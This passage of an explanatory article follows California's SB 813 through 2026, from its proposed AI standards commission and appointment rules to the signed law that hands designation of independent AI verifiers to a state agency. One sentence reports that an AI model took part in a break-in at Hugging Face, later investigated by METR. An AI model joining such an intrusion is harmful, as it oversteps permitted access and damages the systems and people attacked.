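Private organisations would therefore have decided what level of safety was sufficient, while competing for developers' business. A lenient organisation's certificate would have given a developer the same legal protection as a strict one's. The attorney general could have revoked an organisation's designation after a model it certified caused significant harm, but this would not have prevented that harm.

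### The commission of January 2026

In January 2026 McNerney removed the legal presumption and placed a public commission above the private organisations, which the bill now called IVOs. The governor would have appointed six of its eight members, including representatives of civil society, workers and universities, as well as people who understood small AI companies and the most advanced models. The attorney general and the state's director of emergency services would have held the other two seats.

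To prevent conflicts of interest, this version barred members from working for a company that developed or deployed AI. It also barred them from owning shares, except through mutual funds or exchange-traded funds, in any company that developed AI as a significant part of its business. Members could serve at most two four-year terms, and whoever appointed them could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

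The rules also had large gaps. California's redistricting commission imposes a ten-year waiting period on people with political ties, but this bill had none, so the governor could have appointed someone who had just left OpenAI. For a year after leaving the commission, members could not have worked for an IVO, but they could have joined a developer immediately. They would have earned $100 per day of work, which is very little for specialists giving up income from the industry.

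Under the proposal, the commission's main power was to designate IVOs. It had to judge whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but the applicant proposed the definition of acceptable risk, the measures and the target levels. The commission could reject a plan but not modify it, so it could not set thresholds itself.

According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), Fathom argued that IVOs could adapt to new technology better than fixed regulation could. It compared them to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. A federal regulator generally requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to follow the accounting rules, whereas LEED certification is usually optional for building developers. SB 813 was closer to LEED, since AI developers did not have to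 use an IVO.

The bill's opponents in January included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, but also the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Consumer Attorneys of California. The committee's analysis doesn't explain why the consumer groups objected. Some of their objections may date from the 2025 versions, which would have made it harder to sue developers. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on 27 January (FastDemocracy, *SB 813*, 2026).

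### Seven seats and no voting rule

McNerney rewrote the bill again in June, reducing the commission to seven members and giving two seats to businesses. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, sets out this version and the changes McNerney agreed to make to it. The table shows who would have filled each seat.

| Seat | June version | After the July changes |
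|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor |
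| Attorney general, or a designee | Automatic | Automatic |

The June version deleted all of January's conflict-of-interest rules for members. It had to drop some of them, because a representative of an AI business would almost certainly work for one. But it also dropped the rules for the other five seats, so the academic could have owned shares in a developer or relied on its research grants. It also removed the term limit, so members could serve any number of four-year terms, which gave them a reason to please whoever had appointed them.

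California's general ethics law might still have required members to disclose their finances and stay out of some decisions, although it makes allowances for people appointed to represent an industry. A redistricting commission with rules like the proposed AI commission's would reserve two seats for sitting legislators and let the other members work on those legislators' campaigns.

The governor could have given both business seats to AI developers. A hospital group or a bank that used AI would also have qualified, and it might have wanted strict standards for the systems it bought. No rule required either business member to abstain when a standard affected their own company.

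No version of the proposal gave the commission a voting rule, a quorum or a procedure for deadlock. California law generally allows a majority of a public body to act when the statute creating it doesn't specify otherwise, so four of the seven members could probably have adopted a standard. Under that rule, the two business members could not have blocked a standard alone, but with two allies they could have adopted a lenient one. If the members could not agree, there would have been no standard.

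### What the commission could have decided

The June commission was stronger than January's in one respect, because it would have written standards itself instead of approving other people's plans. It had to create two tiers of standards. Minimum compliance standards would test whether an AI system met the safety requirements already in state law, and advanced safety standards would test whether a system substantially exceeded them and followed emerging best practice.

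For the advanced tier, the commission needed criteria for judging whether a system's risk was appropriate, given its purpose, its likely misuse, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Setting these criteria is close to deciding how much risk is acceptable. A strict commission could have used the requirement to publish a capability threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, and the test result that would show a model had reached it.

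The minimum tier would probably have had less effect on the most advanced models. Under SB 53, California largely holds developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, so a standard for complying with that law might only have required each company to meet its own thresholds.

Both tiers would also have been voluntary, according to McNerney's office in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. A developer could have released a model that failed an advanced standard, which made the proposed body comparable to an advisory redistricting commission.

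The second politician in that announcement was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who chaired the committee. Her bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and govern those who applied SB 813's standards. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 did too. A third bill, AB 1709, proposed an e-Safety Advisory Commission, which would have taken over the standards work if created.

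### The arguments in July

Encode, an AI policy group, offered to support SB 813 if the legislature could appoint a meaningful share of the commission, so that no branch of government had undue influence. McNerney agreed to give one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee. But another July change gave the accountancy board president's seat to an accountant the governor would choose, so the governor's share fell only from five seats to four, still a majority.

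The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Assembly committee responded by suggesting that the commission have more staff, or that working groups draft each standard for the commission to approve.

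This objection applies more to designing tests than to deciding how much risk to accept. The June version gave the commission both jobs and guaranteed it almost no staff, so the Chamber had good reason to worry. But AI tests go out of date too quickly for the slow process the Chamber preferred.

The Chamber also complained that the bill did not specify how the commission would adopt its standards. California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, take comments and defend the result in court if challenged. The bill left unclear whether the standards would go through that process, and whether they would be advisory or become requirements in practice. This was a fair criticism, and the committee suggested that the bill's author might tie adoption of the standards to the normal procedure. That would have let developers challenge a standard as too strict and members of the public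 challenge one as too lenient.

TechNet argued that a California standard would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio was considering IVOs and Connecticut was planning a pilot. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, thought a permanent commission was better than technical rules written into law, which might be obsolete before they took effect. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight agency, had recommended in 2024 that California create a council to oversee the state's own use of AI.

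The committee did not comment on the two business seats, the missing conflict-of-interest rules or the lack of a voting rule, and its analysis quoted no arguments about them. In redistricting, people have fought over such details for decades because the losing party studies them closely. The organised opponents of California's proposal were mostly business groups, which had little reason to ask for stricter rules on industry members.

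### How the commission disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) records that the bill passed on 13 August with one change, the removal of "contingency language". The next version no longer depended on AB 1405, but it still contained the commission.

Eleven days later, amendments removed both the commission and the state's duty to develop the two tiers of standards. They gave what remained to the Government Operations Agency, a department under the governor. *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter to McNerney from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, dates the amendments to 24 August.

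The reason for the change is unclear. The Appropriations Committee did not ask for it. The Business Software Alliance welcomed it but did not explain it, and McNerney did not mention the commission in his statement when the bill became law. The change partly answered the Chamber of Commerce's objections, since an agency has staff and an established way of making rules. It also avoided the cost of a new public body and any overlap with the one in AB 1709. Any of these could have been decisive, as could pressure from the governor's office or from companies, but there is no good evidence to show which was.

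Opposition in the legislature shrank. The Assembly passed the final version of the bill 67–6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted it 37–0 the same day. Seven senators had voted against the bill in January. Legislators may have found the bill easier to support without the commission, though it had also changed in many other ways.

The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill, arguing that California was creating official AI assessors before deciding which uses of AI needed outside assessment, and that the bill set no minimum experience for assessors. These are reasonable points, but waiting also has drawbacks. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several earlier Californian bills that lost their audit requirements or failed, and quotes an industry letter describing the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". If a lack of qualified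 auditors is a reason not to require audits, a state that wants audits has to develop auditors first.

### What became law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Some descriptions of SB 813 were already out of date. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text below a summary that still describes the commission.

The signed law requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028, along with the application requirements and procedures for suspending an IVO that falls short. The deadline applies to these rules, so the first IVO could come later. Applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use, and the agency decides whether they are competent and independent enough. This lets IVOs replace an outdated test quickly, but it also lets developers seek out a lenient IVO.

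The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The law doesn't specify a balance between the engineers and the safety experts or require the agency to follow the groups' advice.

The rule on who may pay an IVO changed within days. The text of 24 August defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The signed law omits "financial" and allows the assessed company to pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

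Banning payment by results removes the crudest form of influence, and companies commonly pay their financial auditors on similar terms. But if an IVO earns $2 million of its $5 million annual income from one developer, it may fear losing that 40% even when the developer pays a normal fee and attaches no conditions. The agency could limit how much an IVO may earn from one client, because the law requires it to consider whether financial relationships affect an assessor's judgement. In its June proposal for federal rules, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic suggested government funding or a shared fund instead.

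Help other than money raises the same problem. METR, the non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to investigate the company's Hugging Face break-in, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article excerpted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR worked with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The investigation might have been impossible without OpenAI's help, and few small organisations could afford to buy that many credits themselves. The signed law doesn't mention free access to models, so the agency will have to decide how to treat it.

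No developer has to use an IVO or undergo an audit. The main incentive is again in the courts, though it is much weaker than in 2025. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to get audits to protect themselves in court. The bill's supporters might see that pressure as an advantage, since the bill has no other way to encourage audits.

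StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, covered only audits required by another state law. As of July, the Assembly committee could find no California law requiring an independent audit of an AI system.

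### The three designs compared

The table sets the June commission and the signed law beside California's redistricting commission.

| | AI commission, June version | Signed law | Redistricting commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governor appoints five of seven; two hold seats through their offices | No commission; a state agency designates IVOs | Auditors screen applicants; a lottery fills eight seats; those eight choose six more |
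| Who is barred | Nobody | IVOs under the assessed company's operational or management control, or paid according to results | People with recent political ties, for up to ten years |
| Vote needed | No rule | None; the agency decides | Nine of 14, including three from each group |
| If members deadlock | No rule | Does not arise | State supreme court appoints experts to draw the map |
| Binding force | None; the standards are voluntary | None; an audit may count as evidence in court | Maps become law without the legislature's approval |

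The first and last rows are connected. Legislators could be casual about who sat on the AI commission because its standards would not have been binding. If they had been, developers and their critics would have fought much harder over the seats. The redistricting commission has elaborate rules because its maps can end a politician's career.

But voluntary standards can become binding later. Another law could require developers to meet them, a state agency could refuse to buy systems that didn't, or courts could treat them as the measure of reasonable care. The members a governor had appointed under the loose June rules would then have been making decisions worth billions of dollars, and changing the rules would have meant removing sitting members.

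The signed law gives the governor more control than the June version did. The secretary who runs the Government Operations Agency serves at the governor's pleasure, and the legislature lost the two appointments that Encode had won for it when the commission was removed. Legislators will receive annual reports from the IVOs and a report on the working groups' findings. They could use the reports to write binding standards, but the law doesn't require them to act on them.
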